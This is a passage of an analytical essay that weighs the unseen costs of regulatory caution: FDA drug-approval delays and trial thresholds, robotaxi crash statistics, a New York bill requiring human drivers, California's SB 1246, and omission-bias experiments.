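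*The Positive and Negative Unseen Effects of the FDA* (2014), a blog post, points out that nobody sees the people who would have died from an unsafe drug if the agency had approved it, either. They are alive and don't know they were ever in danger. Kelsey became famous only because other countries had sold the drug she held back, and most officials who correctly reject a dangerous product can never prove they were right.

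Friedman's argument is about incentives, and it holds even if the official has no omission bias. He may believe that deaths from a harmful drug and deaths from delay are equally bad and still ask for the extra trial, because only the first kind can end his career. Any bias would lie with the voters, journalists and politicians who punish him for the first kind and not the second, and they may simply not know about the deaths from delay. The argument also shows only that this pressure favours caution. Drug companies and patients' groups push the other way, so finding out whether the agency ends up too cautious requires counting the deaths of each kind.

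### Counting the deaths

The usual estimate of deaths from delay multiplies the lives a drug would save each year if every suitable patient took it by the years of delay and by the share of those patients who would have received it.

An essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute calculates the deaths caused by the delay in approving streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The FDA approved it in 1987 as an injection for heart attacks, after the application had been pending for two years. About 700,000 Americans a year were hospitalised with a heart attack, and 9 per cent of them died there. Streptokinase reduced these deaths by 18 per cent, or about 11,000 a year, so the essay estimates that the two-year delay caused 22,000 deaths.

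This calculation leaves out the share of patients treated, which amounts to setting it at 100 per cent. The essay defends a similar estimate for an ulcer drug by arguing that a delay postpones the drug's eventual level of use, whatever that is, by the same period. That is correct, so slow uptake in the first months is no objection. But the eventual level may be well below 100 per cent, and the estimate must be reduced accordingly.

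In 1985 researchers stopped a trial comparing a second clot-dissolving drug, TPA, with streptokinase because TPA seemed so much more effective that they thought it unethical to withhold it. In 1987 the FDA's advisers still refused to recommend it. They accepted that it dissolved clots but wanted evidence that patients lived longer, and they were worried about strokes. The essay treats the refusal as a scandal, but an endnote mentions a later study that cast doubt on whether TPA was any better than streptokinase. An estimate of lives lost to delay is only as reliable as the evidence that the drug saves lives, which is the evidence the advisers wanted.

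The best-known estimate concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the risk of dying after a heart attack. In 1978 Wardell wrote that proper use of one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. According to Econlib, beta-blockers were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered animal studies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counts this as a ten-year delay, which at 10,000 lives a year comes to 100,000 deaths.

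Other estimates differ. Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, puts the delay at three years and the deaths at about 30,000. In 1981 the FDA announced that a newly approved beta-blocker might save up to 17,000 lives a year, and the Daily Signal infers from this that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting for it.

They disagree partly because "the delay" could mean several things. The FDA approved one beta-blocker, propranolol, for other conditions in 1968, and approved another, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks in 1981. Clinical evidence for that use dates from about 1974. A count that begins in 1967 therefore includes years in which doctors had no good reason to prescribe the drugs for this purpose, while a count from 1974 to 1981 gives seven years.

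The share treated is uncertain too. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2000) reported a study in which about 92 per cent of heart attack survivors were suitable for beta-blockers. The study projected how many lives wider use would save, so many suitable patients were still going without the drugs almost two decades after timolol's approval. Nobody knows what share of patients would have been treated in 1975, so the 50 per cent in this table is only an illustration.

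| Lives saved per year with full use | Years of delay | Share treated | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 7 | 100% | 119,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 100% | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 50% | 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 50% | 15,000 |

The highest total is about eight times the lowest. Each should be reduced further, because some Americans with heart disease were already taking propranolol and any responsible regulator would have needed time to read the evidence. The totals should also account for side effects. Practolol damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in Britain in the mid-1970s. Wardell knew this and thought careful use could make the harm trivial compared with the benefit.

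The FDA had been worried about tumours, so Americans escaped practolol's actual side effects by luck, much as they had escaped thalidomide while Kelsey was investigating nerve damage. A defender of caution could say that the purpose of waiting is to give unexpected harms time to appear. Even so, the lower rows imply thousands of deaths, which would be a lot of harm to accept for that protection. The figure of 100,000 depends on assumptions that the history doesn't support.

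The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed that someone publish, after each important drug approval, an estimate of the lives lost during the review. When the essay's author raised this with FDA commissioner Frank Young in 1989, Young agreed that such estimates were possible but thought others should make them.

### Faster reviews

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and required it to meet review deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) used this reform to weigh the benefits of faster review against its harms. Mulligan reports their finding that consumers and companies gained significantly, with minimal loss of safety. They estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost, based on drugs introduced under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate of years lost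 excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

In the same year, however, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data, and safety withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs can change the result. Still, the two studies are compatible, because hiring more reviewers can speed up every decision safely, while a deadline may push a reviewer to approve a drug despite doubts.

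Work by Tabarrok, Joseph DiMasi and Christopher Milne also suggests that some delay has no benefit. They examined nearly 200 products from 2004 to 2012. Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, reports that the FDA's divisions for cancer and antiviral drugs approved products about twice as fast as the average and three times as fast as the slowest divisions. The researchers found that neither greater resources, easier work nor lower safety explained the gap. The blog also notes that the FDA had become faster on average than its European counterpart, so the lag that Wardell measured in the 1970s can't be assumed to hold today.

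Faster approval looks less attractive given the record of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This is as large as the largest beta-blocker totals, although it counts illnesses, many of which were not fatal. Vioxx also complicates Friedman's story, because doctors could rarely say that the drug had caused a particular heart attack. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to need painkillers, so the harm became clear only when researchers compared large groups. A trial had already pointed to the danger in 2000, four years before Merck withdrew the drug.

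Under its accelerated programme, the FDA may approve a drug early because it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 cancer uses approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them. The drugs may work for some of the other 26 uses, but patients have been taking them for years without anyone knowing whether they do.

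*Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* (Craven, 2025) describes how the lawyer Patricia Zettler and colleagues responded to proposals to approve drugs without proof that they work. They argue that no risk is acceptable for a drug that does nothing, and that patients who lack evidence have less real choice. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that the FDA's more significant role is to shape innovation. If that is right, Peltzman's count of missing drugs leaves out the rule's effect on the quality of the drugs companies choose to develop.

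Most of the wait now comes before the FDA receives an application. In Senate testimony, Schiller put the average time from the first human trial to the application at nine years. Better software for finding promising molecules will not shorten that period much. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi wrote that faster discovery will make trials and approval the slowest part of the process. They expect companies to press for smaller trials or, in some cases, none.

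### A threshold for each disease

This evidence does not settle how strict the FDA should be. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate an answer for each disease separately. A conventional trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass. That limit is the same for a cancer that kills almost everyone who gets it and a condition that people live with for decades, and they see no reason why it should be.

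Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in the working paper of the same title, explain the model. A new drug is either effective, or useless with side effects, and each possibility has a probability of one half. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease and *n* the number of patients in each half of the trial. The expected harm is then

½ (*N c*₁ *α* + *n c*₁) + ½ (*N c*₂ *β* + *n γ N c*₂).

The first bracket covers the case where the drug is useless. *α* is the chance that it passes anyway, a wrongful acceptance, and *c*₁ is the harm its side effects do to each patient. The *n* patients who take it during the trial suffer that harm whatever the result. The second bracket covers the case where the drug works. *β* is the chance that it fails the trial, a wrongful rejection, and *c*₂ is the harm to each patient who has to go without. The last term is the harm from delay, since everyone with the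 disease waits while the trial enrols more patients. With the value chosen for *γ*, the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each half does 4 per cent as much harm as never approving the drug.

The model measures harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on American data on injuries caused by medical treatment. They set *c*₂ to the severity of the disease, which they calculate from the deaths and disabilities it causes. They then look for the trial size and threshold that minimize the total.

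| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version gives a range of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the usual 2.5 per cent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, including the three most common on the list: chronic obstructive lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The model's results therefore support the critics on deadly diseases, where their examples come from, but contradict them on several conditions that affect millions of people.

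The model's most striking number, a threshold of 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer drugs, is sensitive to its assumptions. If half of all candidates work, about 22 per cent of the drugs approved at that threshold would be useless. If only one in ten worked, 72 per cent would be useless, and the model's recommended threshold would be stricter. The model also counts the whole burden of a disease as the loss when an effective drug is rejected, although many effective cancer drugs add only weeks or months of life. Assuming a smaller benefit would also make the threshold stricter.

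Tabarrok thinks the model errs in the other direction because it treats the supply of candidate drugs as fixed, whereas expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. Econlib quotes an estimate, which its authors call "rough at best", that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because some cancer drugs took longer to reach the market. Tabarrok adds that doctors keep observing an approved drug, so mistaken approvals come to light, while a rejected drug usually disappears and nobody discovers the mistake. This asymmetry favours approval, though the unconfirmed cancer drugs show that checking after approval can take many years.

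### Where the comparison with human checks holds and fails

Friedman's reasoning applies almost unchanged to an official who decides whether a machine may work without a person in charge. If the machine kills someone, he can be blamed for signing the permit, but the deaths that result from keeping a person in charge look like ordinary accidents and illnesses.

Mulligan also points out that while people wait for an approved treatment they do something else, which may not have been tested either. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) gives examples from the pandemic, when governments closed schools and hospitals cancelled appointments without having to prove that either measure was safe or effective. The point applies equally to automation, because a person does the machine's work while it awaits approval, and hospitals that demand a trial of the software have seldom run one on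 their doctors.

The comparison is weaker on what the delay achieves. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to groups, compares the results and ends. If it shows that the drug works, the delay is over. A rule that a person must approve every action may have no end date, and it may produce no comparison between the machine alone and the machine under supervision. A two-year review of a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year results in a total of 20,000 deaths. A permanent check that causes 1,000 deaths a year passes that total in its twenty-first year, and the deaths continue. However, a check that lets the machine work under supervision keeps part of the machine's benefit, while an unapproved drug helps hardly anyone outside the trials.

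Drug regulators also impose some waits that teach them little, so the contrast is not complete. Generic drugs are copies of medicines that doctors have prescribed for years. Yet in 2015, according to Mulligan, the FDA had thousands of generic applications pending and took a median of 42 months to approve one. Epstein and Niazi propose that every demand for evidence should specify the uncertainty it is meant to resolve, a principle that would help in both fields. If a laboratory comparison can settle whether a copy matches the original, patients need not wait for a trial, but a drug for Alzheimer's disease that works in an untried way needs one. A rule requiring human supervision could meet the same standard if it stated what the supervisors were there to find out, required them to record each time they overruled the machine and what happened next, and expired once that question was answered.

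Wardell could estimate how many lives practolol would save each year because researchers had tested it. Without a trial, there is no reliable annual figure to multiply by the years of delay. People who say that human oversight of a machine has caused many unseen deaths often have no such figure. They may be right, but to support the claim they need the kind of study whose delays they object to.

Consent is another difference. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would let patients buy unapproved drugs on prescription, with a warning as conspicuous as a skull and crossbones. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further in *Responsibility and Regulation* (2018), arguing that a manufacturer is not to blame when a patient knowingly takes a dangerous drug and dies, but that those who forbid a drug are morally responsible for the deaths of patients who needed it. Both positions assume that the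 patient can read the label and refuse the drug. A pedestrian has no such choice about an oncoming car, so a warning label on the car could not replace a rule.

Finally, a regulator can withdraw a drug. Withdrawing thalidomide didn't help the children it had already injured, but it prevented further injuries. Tabarrok's case for approving drugs sooner relies on this kind of correction. His argument also applies to a dosing program that a hospital can switch off when the death rate rises, but not to a machine whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

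## Robotaxis and rules that require a human driver

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives with nobody in the driver's seat. With robotaxis, researchers can come closer than with weapons or drugs to counting both the deaths the machine causes and the deaths that result from forbidding it. American police forces record crashes by human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American operator, publishes how many miles its cars cover without a driver.

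### A forecast from 2017

Before these records existed, researchers had to rely on models. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared three policies that would let people use self-driving cars once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars were introduced, how widely people adopted them and how they improved.

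Under the permissive policy, the cars save few lives at first because there are few of them and they drive only slightly better than people. But they improve faster once they are on the road, so a large and much safer fleet exists sooner than if everyone had waited. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy saved more lives than the strict ones in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths, while in others the policies saved about the same number of lives.

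In the largest estimates of lives saved by self-driving cars, most of the benefit comes from cars that are far better than the first ones released and that have replaced much of human driving. In a 2016 speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, put US road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. At that rate, self-driving cars that did all the driving and prevented 10 per cent of deaths would save about 106,000 people in 30 years. To save half a million, they would have to prevent almost half of all road deaths throughout the period.

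The cars that reached the road were safer than the permissive policy required. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and the first large studies of its driverless cars found crash rates more than 50 per cent below those of human drivers. But adoption has been much slower than it would have to be to reach the largest estimates of lives saved. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, a distance Americans drive in about half an hour. Company fleets drove nearly all of those miles, whereas RAND modelled cars for consumers.

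The evidence is less clear on whether the cars improve with experience as fast as the model requires. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger list three estimates of how much lower the crash rate was for Waymo, or the Google project it grew out of, than for human drivers: 64 per cent in 2017, 55 per cent in 2024 and 68 per cent in their own study. The methods differed and the cars moved into harder places, so the cars may have improved even though the estimates stayed roughly flat. Teoh and colleagues conclude only that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

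Releasing the cars early also won't save lives if early crashes force them out of service. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although it had a safety driver at the wheel. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

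### What the crash records show

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, have published two peer-reviewed comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, the first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

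These studies depend on Waymo's mileage figures and on estimates of how many crashes people fail to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids using mileage by comparing only the share of crashes of each type. If intersection crashes fall by more than other crashes, they will make up a smaller share of the total, whatever the mileage. The shares it finds are consistent with Waymo's results, but they don't measure how often the cars crash.

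*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower. They were 86 and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so only a little of Waymo's advantage comes from its modern vehicles. Liability claims tend to arise when someone blames the Waymo car, so they should fall further than crashes do if other drivers cause most of the crashes it is in.

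Teoh and colleagues provide the most useful check on the company's research because they work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. They took the crash reports that all self-driving companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and events such as running over small debris, which left 736.

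Most of the 736 crashes were trivial. The companies had to report even a scraped bumper, which people often don't report to the police. To make the comparison fair, the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted the 22 per cent for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the comparison of rates uses its 64 driverless crashes from that 22 per cent.

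| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 per cent. The human average gives heavy weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo drove little, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67 per cent. The overall figure combines very different results for Phoenix and San Francisco, and Austin's figure is based on two crashes.

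Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It is a preprint, and deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not operate. Motorways are excluded for both, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. The results don't apply to Waymo's competitors. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

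Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another vehicle or a bicycle hit it from a different direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the blame was mixed or unclear. Waymo wrote these accounts, so they may be biased in its favor, though a rear-end collision at a red light is hard to misdescribe.

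The reporters found that when a Waymo made a mistake, it was usually by stopping. One car entered a freeway by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A car can therefore cause harm by doing nothing, and counting only what a machine actively does would miss some of its worst errors.

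### Deaths on the road

All these studies concern crashes, injuries or claims, and none establishes how many deaths robotaxis prevent. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same places had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would still have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. Researchers need far more miles to establish a death rate than a crash rate.

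Attributing a death can also be difficult. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A tally of deaths involving Waymo would include him, although the first collision was with another car. If somebody in the pickup truck near the Golden Gate Bridge had died, a tally of people hit by a Waymo would have left that person out, although the stopped car helped cause the crash.

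### The New York bill

Luis Sepulveda, a Democratic state senator from the Bronx, wants New York to forbid automated vehicles for hire unless a human driver is "seated behind the steering wheel and engaged in the task of driving". In Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People*, the libertarian journalist John Stossel argues that politicians who delay self-driving cars have "blood on their hands". He notes that about 100 Americans die on the roads every day. Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, tells him that robots don't get drunk and that 94 per cent of accidents are due to human error.

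Their evidence is good but they overstate it. Like the figures on soldiers' mistakes, the 94 per cent does not measure how many accidents a machine would avoid. Stossel also treats the insurance figures as independent confirmation from companies with money at stake, but Waymo published the study, and several of its authors had worked on Waymo's crash comparisons. When Sepulveda mentions a child whom a Waymo struck in California, Stossel replies that the child was not injured, but Teoh and colleagues report minor injuries. Waymo says its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to 6, and that a human driver could not have slowed as fast.

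Sepulveda's main reason for the bill is to protect taxi and Uber drivers, many of them immigrants who live in his district. He says he cannot support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. He also doubts that a person would be worse than a machine. But when Stossel presses him, he says that Waymo will make billions and should pay for the disruption. Paying the drivers would address their lost income but make nobody safer, which suggests that safety is not his chief worry.

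Omission bias therefore doesn't explain a demand for a human driver when the demand rests on an interest, such as protecting drivers' jobs. Sepulveda may know that his bill could lead to deaths and still think that the drivers' livelihoods matter more, or he may doubt that it would lead to any. Correcting omission bias would not change his mind in either case. An interest behind the bill doesn't make it wrong, because protecting people's livelihoods is a legitimate aim and Waymo has an interest too. But it is a reason to look for a safer way to serve that aim. A tax on robotaxi rides, for example, could support drivers who lose their work without requiring passengers to ride with a driver who crashes more often.

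The bill's effect on safety also depends on whether its wording requires the person to drive or only to supervise. If the person must drive, passengers lose all of the safety benefit of automation. If the computer may drive under supervision, passengers could keep most of that benefit, although IIHS warns that supervising an automated car is monotonous and that many people trust the car too much. But a company that must pay for both the sensors and a driver may decide not to run the service, and people would then go back to ordinary taxis.

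### Counting the deaths from a mandate

The annual number of deaths caused by such a rule is roughly

miles prevented × human deaths per mile × the proportion of deaths that the machine would avoid.

Suppose a rule keeps robotaxis from driving one billion miles a year, several times what Waymo was driving at the start of 2026, and human drivers cover those miles instead. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American rate in 2024, 12 people would die each year. If robotaxis reduced deaths by 68 per cent, the rule would lead to about 8 additional deaths a year.

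The death rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which reduces the estimate to about 7.5 lives lost. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026), the latest official source, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would reduce it to about 7. The full-year figure is the better guide, because the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate than the whole year.

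Applying a reduction in crashes to deaths is an assumption, and other percentages from the same study give different answers.

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Assumed reduction in deaths | Lives lost per billion miles prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (the starting assumption) | 68% (all crashes) | 8.2 |
| 1.10 (2025) | 68% (all crashes) | 7.5 |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 68% (all crashes) | 6.9 |
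| 1.10 (2025) | 81% (injury crashes) | 8.9 |
| 1.10 (2025) | 35% (San Francisco, all crashes) | 3.9 |

The true reduction could be larger than any of these estimates, since drunk and reckless drivers cause many fatal crashes and a computer doesn't drive drunk or recklessly. It could also be smaller, because the national death rate includes fast rural roads, where robotaxis seldom go. The drivers a taxi rule keeps at work are also professionals, who are probably less likely to be drunk than the average driver at midnight, so replacing them would save fewer lives.

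The formula also assumes that every mile a robotaxi drives replaces a mile of human driving. But robotaxis drive around empty between passengers, and cheap rides may attract people from the subway. If 30 per cent of the billion miles were additional traffic, human drivers would cover only 700 million miles under the rule and kill about 7.7 people. Without the rule, robotaxis would drive the full billion miles and kill about 3.5. The rule would then cause about 4 deaths instead of 7.5. Teoh and colleagues say that enough extra traffic could reverse the benefit. At a 68 per cent reduction, this would happen if more than about two thirds of the miles were additional.

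These numbers are much smaller than the ones Stossel uses. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, which is indeed about 100 a day. At that rate, 7.5 deaths occur in less than two hours. If robotaxis replaced all human driving in the country and cut deaths by 68 per cent, they would save about 68 people a day, but a New York taxi law cannot bring about or prevent that.

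Stossel told Sepulveda that his ban would kill more people than three notorious serial killers, who together murdered about 80. If the assumptions held, a rule that prevented a billion robotaxi miles a year would cause 7 or 8 deaths a year and reach 80 in its eleventh year. His comparison could therefore prove right, but only if the robotaxi industry were far larger than it is now. Those deaths would still be a serious harm from a rule whose main purpose is to protect jobs, and its supporters should have to explain why the rule is justified despite them.

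### Blocked ambulances and California's law

Critics of robotaxis have better reasons than protecting jobs for wanting some human involvement. One is that pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, have not agreed to the risk. Dave Cortese, a California state senator, makes this point in his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?*, saying the cars are on "the same streets as our families and first responders". Pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so the objection is strongest if robotaxis put them at greater risk than human drivers do.

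The evidence for pedestrians is encouraging. Waymo estimates that through 2025 its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers in the same cities. There is less independent evidence. Teoh and colleagues found only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The rate for cyclists was slightly higher than for human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 per cent lower to almost four times as high. Robotaxis could therefore be safer overall but more dangerous for one group of road users.

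Crash statistics also miss people who die because a robotaxi blocked emergency workers. In December 2025 a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights, and several Waymo cars got stuck in the road. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Deaths caused by late ambulances can go as unnoticed as deaths caused by delayed automation, and eight such ambulance deaths per billion miles would cancel the whole saving in the calculation above.

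Until now the companies have had little obligation to clear up these incidents. Conklin (2026) writes on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the law did not require companies to help at the scene, so local emergency staff might have to deal with the car themselves. Cortese's bill, SB 1246, changes this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

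Under the rules described in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), a company whose car crashes, blocks traffic or gets in the way of emergency workers must immediately send a technician who can drive or tow it away. Anyone who drives a car remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. If a whole fleet fails, the company must tell local authorities where its cars are. Cities can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, a generous limit given that a patient can die in much less time.

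None of the listed duties requires a driver in every car. The law keeps people available for when the computer fails and lets it drive the rest of the time. If robotaxis are as safe as the evidence suggests, this kind of human oversight preserves most of their life-saving benefit, which the New York bill would give up. It also suits the problem better, because a technician can move a stalled car out of an ambulance's way, while a driver in every taxi would have almost nothing to do if the computer were allowed to drive.

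The law still has drawbacks, and interest groups also played a part in it. *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, published by the union SEIU 1021, reports that gig drivers had rallied for accountability from robotaxi companies. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to an early version because it prescribed methods instead of setting a performance standard. The legislature later amended the bill, but the criticism still applies to the rule that remote drivers must be in the United States. A target for how quickly a company clears a blocked road would protect patients directly, wherever its staff were based.

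Paying for technicians and staff may slow a company's expansion. If the law delayed 50 million miles of driving a year, the calculation above implies about 0.4 additional deaths a year, so the law would have to prevent one death from a blocked road every two or three years to offset them. Companies will have to record how quickly their technicians respond and how often their cars obstruct emergency workers, and California will publish quarterly summaries for each company. Researchers could then estimate how many deaths the blockages cause.

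## Whether people who ask for human checks are biased

Senator Sepulveda wants to protect taxi drivers' jobs, so omission bias does not explain his bill. But many people who ask for a human check have no job or money at stake, and critics say a bias explains their demand. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim since the 1980s. The original experiments were about vaccines, salad dressing and student loans, so the critics also have to show that the results apply to machines.

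### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who only wants to minimise deaths should accept 9 in 10,000. Only 9 per cent of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 57 per cent chose a limit between 1 and 8, and 23 per cent would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

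The students then learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Now 47 per cent accepted a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000. The number of deaths was the same in both versions, so most of the reluctant students had objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. Some had also objected to compulsion, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a second experiment the average student would vaccinate their own child only if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000, almost the same limit as for a compulsory programme.

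Two variations in the second experiment are especially relevant to machines. Students accepted more deaths, about 7 in 10,000, if vaccinated children died because the vaccine failed to protect them, rather than from side effects. By analogy, people might forgive a robotaxi that brakes too late to avoid a crash more readily than one that swerves into a cyclist. Students accepted fewer deaths, about 4.5 in 10,000, when told that all the deaths from side effects would occur in a small group of susceptible children whom no available test could identify, even though the risk to any given child was unchanged. Ritov and Baron conclude that people hesitate to act when they notice that information is missing, even if they cannot get it. Engineers often know that a machine fails in some conditions without knowing which, so people might hesitate over machines for the same reason. But more testing may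 supply the missing information about a machine, and then it makes sense to hesitate.

In one story from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan orders the dressing himself and John keeps quiet. Ivan gets a stomach ache both times, and John wins. Of 57 students, 65 per cent rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. Most of those who made the distinction said that John did less to cause the stomach ache when he kept quiet.

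A second group of students read that John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it, so John's intention was the same in both endings. Nearly all the students recognised this, but 10 of these 33 students still thought the recommendation was worse.

In another experiment, 48 students had to make the choice themselves. A patient had a 20 per cent chance of brain damage from an infection, and a treatment would remove that risk but carried a 15 per cent risk of its own. The students rated both options from the point of view of a doctor, a patient and a health official. They preferred doing nothing, the more dangerous option, in 13 per cent of cases. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two risks, making treatment more dangerous, students preferred treatment in 2 per cent of cases. The difference is real, but the students chose the safer option in most cases.

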